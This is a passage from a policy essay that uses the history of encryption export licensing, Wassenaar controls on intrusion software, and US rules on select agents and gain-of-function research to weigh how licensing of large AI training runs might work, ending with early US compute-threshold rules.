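As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method that he called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in source code and in English instructions. He submitted these to the State Department in June 1992, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Officials told him that he needed a license to export any of the three. They dropped the requirement for the paper only in June 1995, after he had sued. The source code could not encrypt anything as it stood, because Bernstein had left out an essential component. The rules did not control components of that kind, and he wanted to show that the government's distinction between controlled and uncontrolled programs made no sense.

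A federal district court ruled for Bernstein in 1996. That December, President Clinton moved the licensing of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The new rules still required a license to post encryption source code on a website that foreigners could reach. In 1997, the district court ruled against these rules too.

The government appealed, and in May 1999 a three-judge panel upheld the ruling two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as economists use graphs. The First Amendment therefore limited the government's power to require a license before publication. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline, and a disappointed applicant could not go to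 court. Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is speech, and it rested on officials' unlimited discretion and the lack of safeguards as well as on the burden on scientists.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used source code to communicate, but thought that most people who exported it wanted to give others a working tool. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rule was unlawful as applied to him, while leaving it in force for everyone else. The majority instead responded to the overinclusive rule by striking down the licensing of source code, because it burdened scientists.

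In September 1999, Chief Judge Hug withdrew the majority's opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before that panel ruled, and the case ended without another appeals decision on the merits. The withdrawn opinion is therefore weak authority on whether free speech limits the licensing of AI models.

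### How the government relaxed the rules

Clinton's 1996 order also let companies export strong encryption if they arranged for someone to keep spare keys that authorized officials could obtain. Best reports objections that spare keys are only as safe as the people who hold them, and that a repressive government might use them to read the messages of human rights activists. In September 1998 the administration announced that it would also allow sales of strong products to banks, insurers and the health sector in some 45 countries after a single review.

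In January 2000 the Commerce Department went much further and let companies export encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad without a license for each sale. Companies still had to submit most products for a technical review beforehand and report many sales afterwards. Anyone who published encryption source code on the internet had to send the government a copy or the web address. Exports to embargoed countries such as Cuba and Iran remained illegal.

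The government replaced most refusals with a requirement that exporters show officials their products and report where they went. This served one of the original purposes of licensing, to keep the NSA informed about commercial encryption.

### Weak keys in 2015

Before a browser sends anything private to a website, the two systems select a method of encryption. In the 1990s, programmers included weak "export-grade" options so that the systems could connect when one side had only software that the United States allowed to be exported. Many programs and websites kept these options long after 2000.

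In March 2015, researchers at the French institute INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA disclosed a weakness called FREAK. They had built a tool to test how encryption programs react to unexpected messages. Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) explains that the tool revealed that some modern programs accepted export-grade keys they had not requested. An attacker who could interfere with a connection could therefore make it use a 512-bit key, even though both ends supported much stronger ones.

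Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues at the University of Michigan scanned all public web servers that offered encrypted connections to see which accepted export-grade keys. According to Security Innovation's *FREAK encryption vulnerability exposes secure communications* (2015), about a third of the 14 million sites surveyed were vulnerable. Visitors were at risk only if their browser also had the flaw, which Safari, Internet Explorer and the Android browser did, but Chrome and Firefox did not. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reported that researchers broke the weak key of the NSA's own website for about $100.

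Later that year, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, described a related weakness called Logjam. It affected another method of agreeing on a key, and every modern browser had it because the flaw was in the shared technical standard. Many websites shared 512-bit numbers, and the researchers did the lengthy calculation needed to defeat the most common one. They showed that this was enough to weaken connections to 80 percent of the servers that still supported the export option for this method. The security site Darknet reports that 8.4 percent of the million most popular web domains, or about 84,000, were initially vulnerable.

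The FREAK and Logjam percentages are shares of different groups of websites, so they do not show which weakness was worse. They count sites that would have accepted weak encryption, not people whose messages anyone read. In *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian (2016), one of the Logjam researchers, argues that the export rules weakened the design of encryption standards so much that they directly harmed people using modern software. Programmers who made mistakes and website owners who never switched off the old options share the blame. But the weak options existed because of the license requirement, and in 2015, years after the government relaxed the requirement, they exposed shoppers and bank customers who had never been its target.

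### How training runs differ from encryption software

Anyone with a copy of an encryption program could make another for almost nothing, whereas a large training run needs a data center. Officials would therefore find it easier to enforce a license requirement for large training runs than the NSA found it to keep encryption software inside the country. That advantage lasts only until the run is finished, because a trained model is a computer file. If its developer publishes it or a thief steals it, other people can copy it as easily as PGP.

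The two kinds of license also differ in how much the risk depends on the applicant. The NSA worried about unknown foreigners who might use Netscape's browser, not about whether Netscape could write one safely, and a review of the company could reveal little about those users. A license for AI training could examine the developer, whose precautions affect the risk of an accident. It would help less against misuse by the developer's customers, because a review of the developer would reveal little about their intentions, just as a review of Netscape could not show what its users intended.

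AI developers might still respond to a compute threshold as Netscape responded to the 40-bit limit, by giving everyone the version that needs no license. A model trained with less computation is usually less capable but not necessarily less safe for its users, whereas a shorter encryption key always gives its user less protection.

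## Export controls on intrusion software, 2013 to 2022

In December 2013, 41 countries agreed to require export licenses for products used to break into computers. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. But people who protect computers also break into them, to find weaknesses before criminals do, and the agreed text covered much of their work.

### Spyware and the Wassenaar Arrangement

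These countries belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group founded in 1996 whose members promise to control exports of the weapons and dual-use goods on a common list. Members change the list by consensus, and each writes its own licensing rules. Hinck (2018) points out in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that the group cannot bind its members.

During the Arab Spring uprisings, which began in late 2010, the public learned that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Human rights organizations sued a French company that had supplied Libya's government with equipment that activists said enabled torture. Britain then proposed an export control on intrusion software, which takes over a person's phone or computer, and France proposed one on systems that monitor traffic across a whole network.

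The two proposals had opposite faults, according to *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology* by Privacy International, which had campaigned for controls and cautiously welcomed these. The French control covered a monitoring system only if it met every item on a long list, so it might miss some of the most worrying systems. The British definition was so broad that it could cover more products than anyone intended.

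Kevin Wolf, then the Commerce Department's head of export controls, told Congress that the Wassenaar members had in mind the products of Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma/FinFisher in Germany and Vupen in France (*Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*, 2016).

### How the definition reached defenders

The agreed definition of intrusion software covers software designed or modified to avoid detection by "monitoring tools", such as antivirus programs, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". The software must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal execution so that the program runs instructions from outside.

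The members controlled the products that create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology", or technical knowledge, for developing it. They did not control the intrusion software itself because, as Wolf explained, anyone with an infected phone could then become an exporter by forwarding an email.

Suppose a researcher in Poland discovers a flaw in an American company's program. To show that the flaw is serious, she writes an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to take control of a computer. Her exploit gets past the computer's "sandbox", a protection that isolates one program from the rest of the machine, and makes the computer run her instructions, so it meets both parts of the definition. If she sends the company her unpublished notes on how the exploit works so that it can fix the flaw, she is exporting technology for developing intrusion software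 and needs a license. A spyware firm selling the same knowledge to a secret police force would also need one.

Penetration testers have a similar problem. A bank may hire them to attack its network and report how they got in. Their tools have to evade antivirus programs and take over machines, or the test would not show what a real attacker could do. The bank has agreed to be attacked, unlike a dissident whose device is hacked, but the definition of intrusion software did not mention consent. The same overlap between attack and defense later complicated limits on AI models with cyber skills.

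The controls also exempted anything publicly available. The researcher could apparently publish her exploit without a license, making it available even to spyware firms, but needed one to send it privately to the only company able to fix the flaw. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, warned of extensive damage to research and defensive software, and proposed other wording that they thought would still protect dissidents.

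### The American proposal of May 2015

The United States was slower than other members to put the controls into law. Its first attempt was *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau proposed to require a license for exports to every destination except Canada. It stated that the controls covered penetration testing products, and it allowed almost no exceptions apart from exports to or for the US government.

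Officials would look favorably on exports to most foreign subsidiaries of American companies, to some of those companies' business partners, and to government agencies in a few allied countries. They would judge other applications case by case, considering human rights among other factors. They would normally refuse applications for products with "rootkit" or "zero-day" capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. Skilled attackers use both, so a tester who imitates them may need both.

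The bureau usually publishes Wassenaar changes as final rules. This time it asked for comments first, because officials had begun to worry while drafting the rule that the control on technology could damage the country's cyber defenses. The bureau wrote that it did not know how the rule would affect businesses. It received more than 260 comments within 60 days, and Wolf described virtually all of them as negative.

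Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, expected the company to need thousands of licenses, perhaps tens of thousands, because the rule could cover emails, bug reports and conversations about flaws. They wanted a permanent exception for anyone reporting a flaw to the company that could fix it. Symantec, a maker of security software, told Congress it expected to need at least 1,000 new licenses, compared with fewer than a dozen at the time, and that each application would take an average of six months to prepare. The bureau estimated 58 minutes, but that covered only the form, while Symantec's figure presumably included the legal and technical work behind it.

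The U.S. House of Representatives' *Wassenaar* (2017), the record of a January 2016 hearing, gives more detailed examples. The software company VMware described a flaw reported by a researcher in Poland who worked for a Dutch firm. VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, the engineers who wrote the fix were in India, and several of its staff in the United States were foreign citizens. Sharing the exploit with a foreign citizen at the next desk would also have counted as an export. Microsoft described a German infrastructure company that suspects an intruder on its network and calls in American experts, who would have to wait weeks or months for permission to bring their tools.

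These companies had an interest in light regulation, and most were predicting harm. They overstated some of it. VMware listed a license to send the exploit from the United States to Canada, but the proposal exempted exports to Canada. In another of Microsoft's examples, the researcher and the software maker were both in the United States, so they would have needed a license only if a foreign citizen took part.

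The companies' objection about delay is stronger. Officials would probably have approved most of these applications, but approval that takes several weeks is of little use to a company while an intruder is copying its files. A license requirement can therefore do serious harm even if officials never refuse a careful applicant. The delays would also have undermined the rule's purpose, because spyware often depends on unrepaired flaws, and slower repairs would leave spyware companies with more of them to use.

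### Evidence from countries that had the controls

A State Department official told the hearing that most other members had applied the controls for over a year "without apparent controversy". This may be because the American version was stricter. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted that the British rules did not try to control exploits and did not affect the reporting of flaws (EFF, 2015). Some of the overinclusion therefore came from how American officials applied the shared text.

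But the rules caused some trouble abroad. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from Pwn2Own, a contest in Japan where researchers demonstrate new exploits, because it could not get licenses quickly enough in the countries involved. The company had spent more than $1 million studying the rules, according to SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*. Symantec told the hearing that it was holding back a product in one country while its lawyers worked out what to do.

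A British student removed exploits from his dissertation (The Register, *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research*, 2015). He blamed the Wassenaar Arrangement and his university's ethics board, so the board might have stopped him anyway. These cases show that uncertainty about the rules changed what some defenders did, but nobody seems to have counted how many withheld research.

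### Rewriting the shared text

At a hearing in January 2016, Wolf said only that the government would not make the proposed rule final. Ann Ganzer, a State Department official, said at the same hearing that with the information she now had, "clearly we would have negotiated differently", according to Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016). In March the Commerce Secretary announced that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed from the list.

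Congress had heard that a better American rule would not be enough, because VMware received reports of flaws from many countries, and a researcher in another member state might need a license from her own government to send one. But changing the list required consensus, and in December 2016 the American delegation failed to persuade the other 40 members to accept narrower wording. The broad definition, which had also been adopted by consensus, therefore stayed on the list.

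A second attempt succeeded in December 2017. Members narrowed the wording from software that operates or communicates with intrusion software to software for its "command and control". Security products may communicate with malicious software to study or remove it, but only an attacker or a tester is likely to give it commands. Members also exempted software updates authorized by the owner or administrator of the system. The updated software must not itself be intrusion software or a tool for creating, controlling or delivering it, according to *Export Controls* (2017), a summary by the law firm Dechert.

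Most importantly for researchers, the controls no longer applied to technical knowledge shared for "vulnerability disclosure", such as reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it, or for "cyber incident response", such as helping a company deal with an attack. The Polish researcher could now send her notes to the American company. Governments could still check whether people who claimed the exemption qualified for it.

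Hinck doubted that this solved the whole problem, because the definition of intrusion software was still broad and a legitimate tool might serve neither purpose. A penetration test, for example, usually happens before there is any incident to respond to.

### The license exception for cybersecurity exports

The United States adopted the controls in October 2021 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), which also created a license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). A license exception lets a company export without applying for a license if the export meets certain conditions. The rule took effect on March 7, 2022, and the bureau finalized it that May.

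ACE allowed exports to most destinations without a license, but not to embargoed countries such as Iran. It also excluded most government buyers in a longer list of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Exporters could not use it if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use the product on a computer system without the system owner's permission. Consent, which was not part of the 2013 definition, could now determine whether an exporter needed a license.

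The following hypothetical exports show how the tests worked for an American company selling a controlled penetration testing tool.

| Buyer | License needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A German bank testing its own network | No | The export passes all three tests |
| The Saudi interior ministry | Yes | End user |
| A private company in Iran | Yes | Destination |
| A German detective who seems likely to read other people's email | Yes | Purpose |

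The 2015 proposal would have required a license for all four sales. Most private buyers in China and Russia did not qualify for ACE, but there were exceptions for banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of American companies. There were also exceptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

### Who still had to do the paperwork

Lawyers disagreed about how much of the burden ACE removed. Mayer Brown (2021) said it covered most American cybersecurity items and most destinations. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) said it depended so much on the facts of each case that it would help with only a narrow subset of exports. Both could be right, since an exception may cover most countries and still require exporters to investigate each sale. For example, a seller has to find out whether a private customer is acting for a government, which is hard if the customer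 is a freelance researcher the seller knows only by email.

Large companies can employ lawyers to work through the export rules. A small testing firm may turn down foreign customers instead, as some small software firms left encryption out of their products in the 1990s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Releases Interim Final Rule on Export Controls for Cybersecurity Items* explains that published information remained outside the controls unless someone built it into a proprietary product. This exemption eased the burden on researchers who publish their work, but it also let repressive governments download published tools.

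### Whether the controls stopped spyware companies

The controls did reach some of the intended companies. Italy at first gave Hacking Team a general export license, then revoked it in 2016. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without the required license. Italy's initial approval also shows that licensing protects dissidents only if officials are willing to refuse companies in their own country.

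Other sales continued. The European Union had the intrusion software controls from 2015, but Hinck reported continuing revelations that European companies were selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators. The controls may still have reduced sales, since nobody knows how many would have taken place without them. Israel, home of the spyware company NSO Group, is not a Wassenaar member, but its law adopts the Wassenaar controls automatically. Even under those controls, a government that regards spyware sales as useful diplomacy can approve them.

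At the 2016 hearing, Michael McCaul, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked why the government had not chosen sanctions, which would affect bad actors more directly. In November 2021 the Commerce Department restricted American exports to NSO by adding the company to a list of foreign firms that act against US interests. This entity-based rule required nothing from researchers who did not deal with NSO. But officials can list a company only after they learn what it does, and its owners may start another under a new name.

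### Purpose and consent in AI training

Exemptions based on purpose suit penetration testing because the tester can show a contract in which the network's owner agrees to the attack. An AI developer has no comparable document when a training run begins, and its stated purpose, even if honest, would reveal little about what its customers will do. Exemptions based on the end user have the same weakness unless the developer plans to supply only a few known customers.

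The 2017 exemption for sharing knowledge would be easier to adapt. If a licensing law covered technical knowledge about large training runs as well as the runs themselves, a developer who discovered that a common training method made models dangerous might need permission to warn a foreign competitor. Lawmakers could exempt such warnings from the start, whereas the Wassenaar members took four years to exempt reports of software flaws.

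## Permits for research on dangerous pathogens

An American microbiologist who wants to keep plague bacteria must register her laboratory with the government. The FBI checks the background of everyone with access, and inspectors visit to see whether the staff work safely and keep the bacteria locked up. Officials who licensed encryption and hacking tools asked mainly where the product was going, and exporters of penetration testing tools have to find out about their buyers. For pathogens, officials examine the applicant's own intent and competence, as they would have to do when licensing large AI training runs.

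### How the select agent program works

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a collection that supplies microbes to laboratories. He used a forged letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. The staff became suspicious only when he phoned to complain about slow delivery, and police found the vials unopened in his car. No law prohibited him from possessing the bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. In *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, Morse (2015), who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and had helped design the program, describes this case as its origin.

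A 1996 law required officials to list the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, now called select agents, and to register laboratories that sent or received them. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to several American offices. When the FBI asked which laboratories had anthrax, the CDC's list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had not sent or received any since April 1997 did not have to register.

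Congress then passed two stricter laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose, and barred "restricted persons" from possessing select agents. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required laboratories to register if they possessed select agents at all, and let officials inspect the facilities.

The government screens for intent by fingerprinting everyone who needs access and checking whether they are a "restricted person". The grounds for restriction include a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, illegal drug use, a dishonorable discharge and, for most foreigners, citizenship of a country that the United States considers a sponsor of terrorism. These are only proxies for intent, so the check excludes a microbiologist with an old conviction for tax fraud but not one who has a grudge and a clean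 record.

Inspectors assess competence, so a laboratory needs suitable containment, trained staff, and plans for security and emergencies. At the end of 2012, the program had more than 400 registered facilities and about 13,000 approved people.

Charles Schable, a regulator who directed a federal bioterrorism preparedness program, said that scientists handling the most dangerous organisms "don't need select agent rules" because they would be careful anyway, according to The Scientist's *Feared Rules Save Research Time*. The government later reduced the burden on some of these scientists by varying the controls by how dangerous each agent was. It had applied the same controls to every agent and toxin on its list until 2012, when it chose 13 of the 65 as the most dangerous and kept the strictest security for those.

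A person with some training can also obtain many select agents, including anthrax, without a license by isolating them from nature. Morse cites a review of incident reports from 2004 to 2010 that found no thefts and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. That is a good record, but nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules. Laboratories also filed 639 reports of releases in those years, so accidents still happened at laboratories that had passed inspection.

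### Research before and after the laws

Many scientists expected the laws to drive people out of the field. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues looked for evidence of this in published papers on anthrax and Ebola (*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, 2010). As a control, they used papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that often infects hospital patients but is not a select agent.

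After 2002, scientists published more papers a year, new authors joined the field, and more institutions worked together. A few large institutions did not take over the research, although some people had feared they would. But the government got fewer papers for its money. The table gives the papers published per million dollars of American funding, as reported in CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010). The last column is calculated from the other two.

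| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Klebsiella* papers, the control, also became more expensive, so the laws cannot explain the whole increase. If the cost of anthrax and Ebola papers would otherwise have risen by the same factor as the control, it rose by an additional factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

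Even these smaller figures may have little to do with the laws. Funding for biodefense surged after the anthrax letters, just as the laws took effect, and new money often goes first into buildings and staff, with papers following years later. Research on *Klebsiella* presumably had no such surge, so using it as a control cannot correct for the surge's effects. Morse adds that the study did not account for the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals, or universities' growing habit of charging salaries to grants. Dias and colleagues acknowledged that they could not match funding to particular papers. Counting papers also gives a vaccine trial the same weight as a minor finding.

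The results on collaboration are also hard to interpret. Americans wrote more Ebola papers with foreign scientists than before. They wrote fewer anthrax papers with them, but only in work that did not use live, virulent bacteria. The laws barely restricted that work, so either they made people cautious about it anyway or something else caused the decline. Authors also left select agent research faster than they left *Klebsiella* research, though some may have been graduate students who changed fields after their degrees.

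Interviews show more clearly how the rules could slow a laboratory down. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army institute, told Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that clearance for the most secure type of laboratory took her about a month in 1998. By the time of the study, a newcomer waited six to nine months to enter even the second most secure type. Her team had also spent nine months trying to obtain a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. Some of these delays came from Army rules stricter than the federal ones.

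Few scientists wanted to abolish the license, however. In a survey cited by Morse, 93 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these organisms, and they rated the background check as the most effective part. They complained more about paperwork, inventories and the cost of security. Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that officials estimated the first-year cost at $23,400 to $730,400 per institution.

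Some institutions instead stopped select agent research because of the expense and administrative work, according to people interviewed for *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018). There were too few interviews to show how common this was. Some scientists have suggested that many curators destroyed their collections of microbes rather than register them, but nobody has a reliable count. The laws could also frighten people who had no thought of bioterrorism. *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*, in Popular Science, described a student who faced prison under the 2001 law for keeping old specimens.

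### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI first investigated Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. It later cleared him, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth $5.8 million. By then investigators had concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher who had worked at the same institute for almost 30 years. He killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence against him.

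The finding is still in dispute. The FBI relied on genetic evidence that linked the spores to a flask in Ivins's care, and on his late hours in the laboratory and his behavior. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that the genetic evidence was consistent with this link but did not prove it, and that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. Other people had access to the flask, and some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the spores at the institute unnoticed.

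If the FBI was right, giving Ivins access to anthrax was a serious false approval. He was a leading expert who had helped to develop anthrax vaccines, so no test of competence would have stopped him. A panel of psychiatrists who reviewed his medical records concluded in 2011 that his history should have kept him from getting a security clearance, and that the Army could have learned of it. The letters came before the stricter background checks, but those checks did not exclude him either, and he kept working at the institute for years after 2002. If the FBI was wrong, the culprit may still have been an insider, because the spores belonged to a strain that laboratories used for research.

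A defensive program can create the danger it is meant to reduce. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* describes high-containment laboratories as essential to defense against a biological attack and also as a possible source of materials and training for one.

Officials responded with rules against "insider threats". Anyone who works with the 13 most dangerous agents now needs a suitability assessment before getting access, and further assessments afterwards. Laboratories must also train staff every year to recognize and report suspicious behavior.

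These measures could detect a change that a single background check would miss, but they will mostly flag harmless people. Suppose one of the program's 13,000 approved people is dangerous, and an assessment has a 90 percent chance of flagging that person and a 1 percent chance of flagging anyone else. It would flag about 130 harmless people. If laboratories suspended everyone flagged, they would probably stop the dangerous person, but they would also interrupt the careers of the others. The FBI's mistake about Hatfill suggests that further investigation would not always distinguish the harmless people from the dangerous one.

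### The pause of 2014

Screening people does not settle whether some experiments should happen at all. In 2011 the public learned that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. This was gain-of-function research, meaning work that gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Both leaders were experts with secure laboratories and American government funding, and nobody seriously suspected them of wanting to hurt anyone.

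Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that their results would help health agencies recognize dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines early. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape or that someone would copy the experiment. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, he expected such an accident less than once in 33 billion years.

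Lipsitch and Inglesby based their estimate on the record of accidents in secure laboratories generally, while Fouchier counted the particular safeguards in his own, so he was in effect objecting that their estimate was overinclusive. But his figure allows almost no chance that precautions would fail in a way he had not thought of. Even if the true risk were 1 in 100,000, a tenth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate, a pandemic that killed ten million people would mean 100 expected deaths for each year of work, and an experiment would need large benefits to justify that.

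In 2014 the CDC, one of the two agencies that run the select agent program, disclosed accidents that made it harder to share Fouchier's confidence. One of its laboratories might have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax, and another had sent a dangerous flu virus to colleagues who expected a mild one.

That October, the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) The pause halted 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Over the next three years, the NIH exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS.

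An agency could grant an exemption if it considered the research urgently necessary for public health or national security. The MERS researchers, for example, said that testing vaccines and drugs required animals the virus could infect. A team could not get an exemption merely by proving that its laboratory was safe. The NIH exempted ten of the 21 projects, which suggests that the pause covered a good deal of work the government wanted done. The exemptions do not show that the other eleven projects were harmful or that all ten exempted projects were safe.

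### From case-by-case review to a ban

The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after more than three years. The Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department, now had a committee to review proposals for the most worrying experiments one at a time, under guidance the White House had issued that January. Reviewers asked whether the benefits justified the risks and whether the scientists could learn the same thing more safely. They also asked whether the scientists and their institution had shown they were able and willing to do the work safely, so competence could now help an applicant, which it could not do under the pause.

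NIH staff decided which proposals the committee saw and sent it only a handful. Biosafety advocates objected that an agency with an interest in funding the research was choosing what its reviewers would examine. Many virologists found the definitions vague and worried about delays. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy. Researchers and their universities would check for risky work across many more pathogens, and government departments would review the most dangerous proposals.

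The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), directing officials to replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

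The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took more than 14 months and is dated July 20. The policy combines a ban with a license. It bars federal funding for any experiment that could seriously damage society and that either seeks one of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing one. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. If an experiment only might lead to such an outcome, an independent body reviews it, normally within 90 days.

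Applicants for this review must submit a plan to reduce the risk by changing the experiment so that it involves no dangerous research. A plan for doing dangerous research safely does not qualify, so a laboratory with Fouchier's precautions faces the same ban as one without them.

The policy also bans federal funding of life sciences research in "countries of concern", a rule based on where the work happens and who does it. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that for other research, the government has moved from a limited list of pathogens to a test based on the consequences of the research. This test can cover organisms nobody has thought to list, but applying it requires someone to predict what an experiment will produce.

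The lead scientist is the first to predict whether the work will be dangerous, and certifies that prediction in writing. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the certifications that work is not dangerous, and a scientist who fails to recognize and report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years. A cautious researcher may well drop a harmless project rather than risk misjudging it.

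Biosafety advocates see good reasons to accept that drawback. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who writes for the group Biosafety Now, welcomed an end to experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He also approved of the review for doubtful cases, because no list can anticipate everything biologists might do, and of making the lead scientist responsible. Advocates do not think the confidence of the scientists who run an experiment should decide whether it goes ahead, because the people who would die in a pandemic have no say.

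Critics in virology and medicine think the ban will stop research that protects people. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported warnings that limits on carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. A report from the National Academies credited earlier work on select agents with vaccines and drugs against smallpox, anthrax and Ebola. The policy allows the development of essential medical products, but scientists cannot always tell which basic experiment will lead to one. Drug developers also study how viruses become resistant to a new treatment, and resistance is one of the seven outcomes. Most such studies may pass because they could not do serious damage, but a researcher would have to be sure of that before applying. The policy has a faster review for declared emergencies, but by then it may be late to start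 basic research.

The advocates' case seems strong for the few experiments that could start a pandemic. It is weaker for routine work near the edge of the definition, where the effect depends on how reviewers interpret phrases such as "substantial risk".

These rules are tied to federal funding, so they do not bind some laboratories. A university that receives federal funds must also look for and report dangerous work in its privately funded projects, while a company without federal funds is only encouraged to adopt similar oversight. The 2025 order called for a strategy on private research within 180 days, but the 2026 policy leaves the question to a working group and states that a complete ban would need new legislation.

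As of early October 2026, the 2025 suspension was still in force while agencies prepared to carry out the new policy. Their guidance to research institutions is due in mid-November.

### What inspectors could check at an AI developer

Much of what select agent inspectors check has a counterpart at a company that trains AI models. Inspectors check who can enter the laboratory, how its staff would detect an intruder, and what the staff would do after an accident. Before a training run began, an AI developer could tell an inspector who can access its trained models, whether it would notice a theft, and who has the authority to stop the run.

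Inventories would help less, because a thief needs only a trace of a bacterial culture to grow more, and the flask looks as full as before. Copying a model likewise leaves the original in place. Since a count of what remains will not reveal either theft, the license has to control access. AI developers have the advantage that their computers can record who copied a file.

Inspectors could also check whether a developer has a procedure for unexpected dangers. Under the 2026 policy, a scientist whose experiment turns out to be dangerous must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A similar condition for AI would require the developer to test a model during training and stop the run if the model showed a dangerous ability. This condition would work only if the tests could detect that ability.

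Before the run, reviewers would have a harder task than a select agent inspector, who knows what plague does before anyone applies to keep it. Nobody knows exactly what a new model will be able to do. In this respect a training run is closer to a gain-of-function experiment. Fouchier and his critics disagreed enormously about the risk of such experiments, even though they had decades of laboratory accidents to learn from.

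Competence is also easier to define in microbiology. Morse notes that Germany has required scientists who work with dangerous pathogens to have certain qualifications and a state license since 1900. When the United States wrote its first select agent rules, it could incorporate a government manual on laboratory safety that was already in its fourth edition. An office that licensed training runs would need something comparable before its inspectors could tell a careful developer from one that only describes its precautions well.

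## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have set legal thresholds for the amount of compute used in a training run. A developer that exceeds a threshold can usually continue training, but it must meet reporting, testing or publication requirements. American lawmakers have mostly used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Since 2024, they have also considered how much the developer earns or spends, so the legal trigger now depends partly on the company rather than on the training run alone.

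### From the executive order to the state laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government if they were training or planned to train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it behave harmfully. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, presumably because a specialized model could be dangerous at a much smaller size. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

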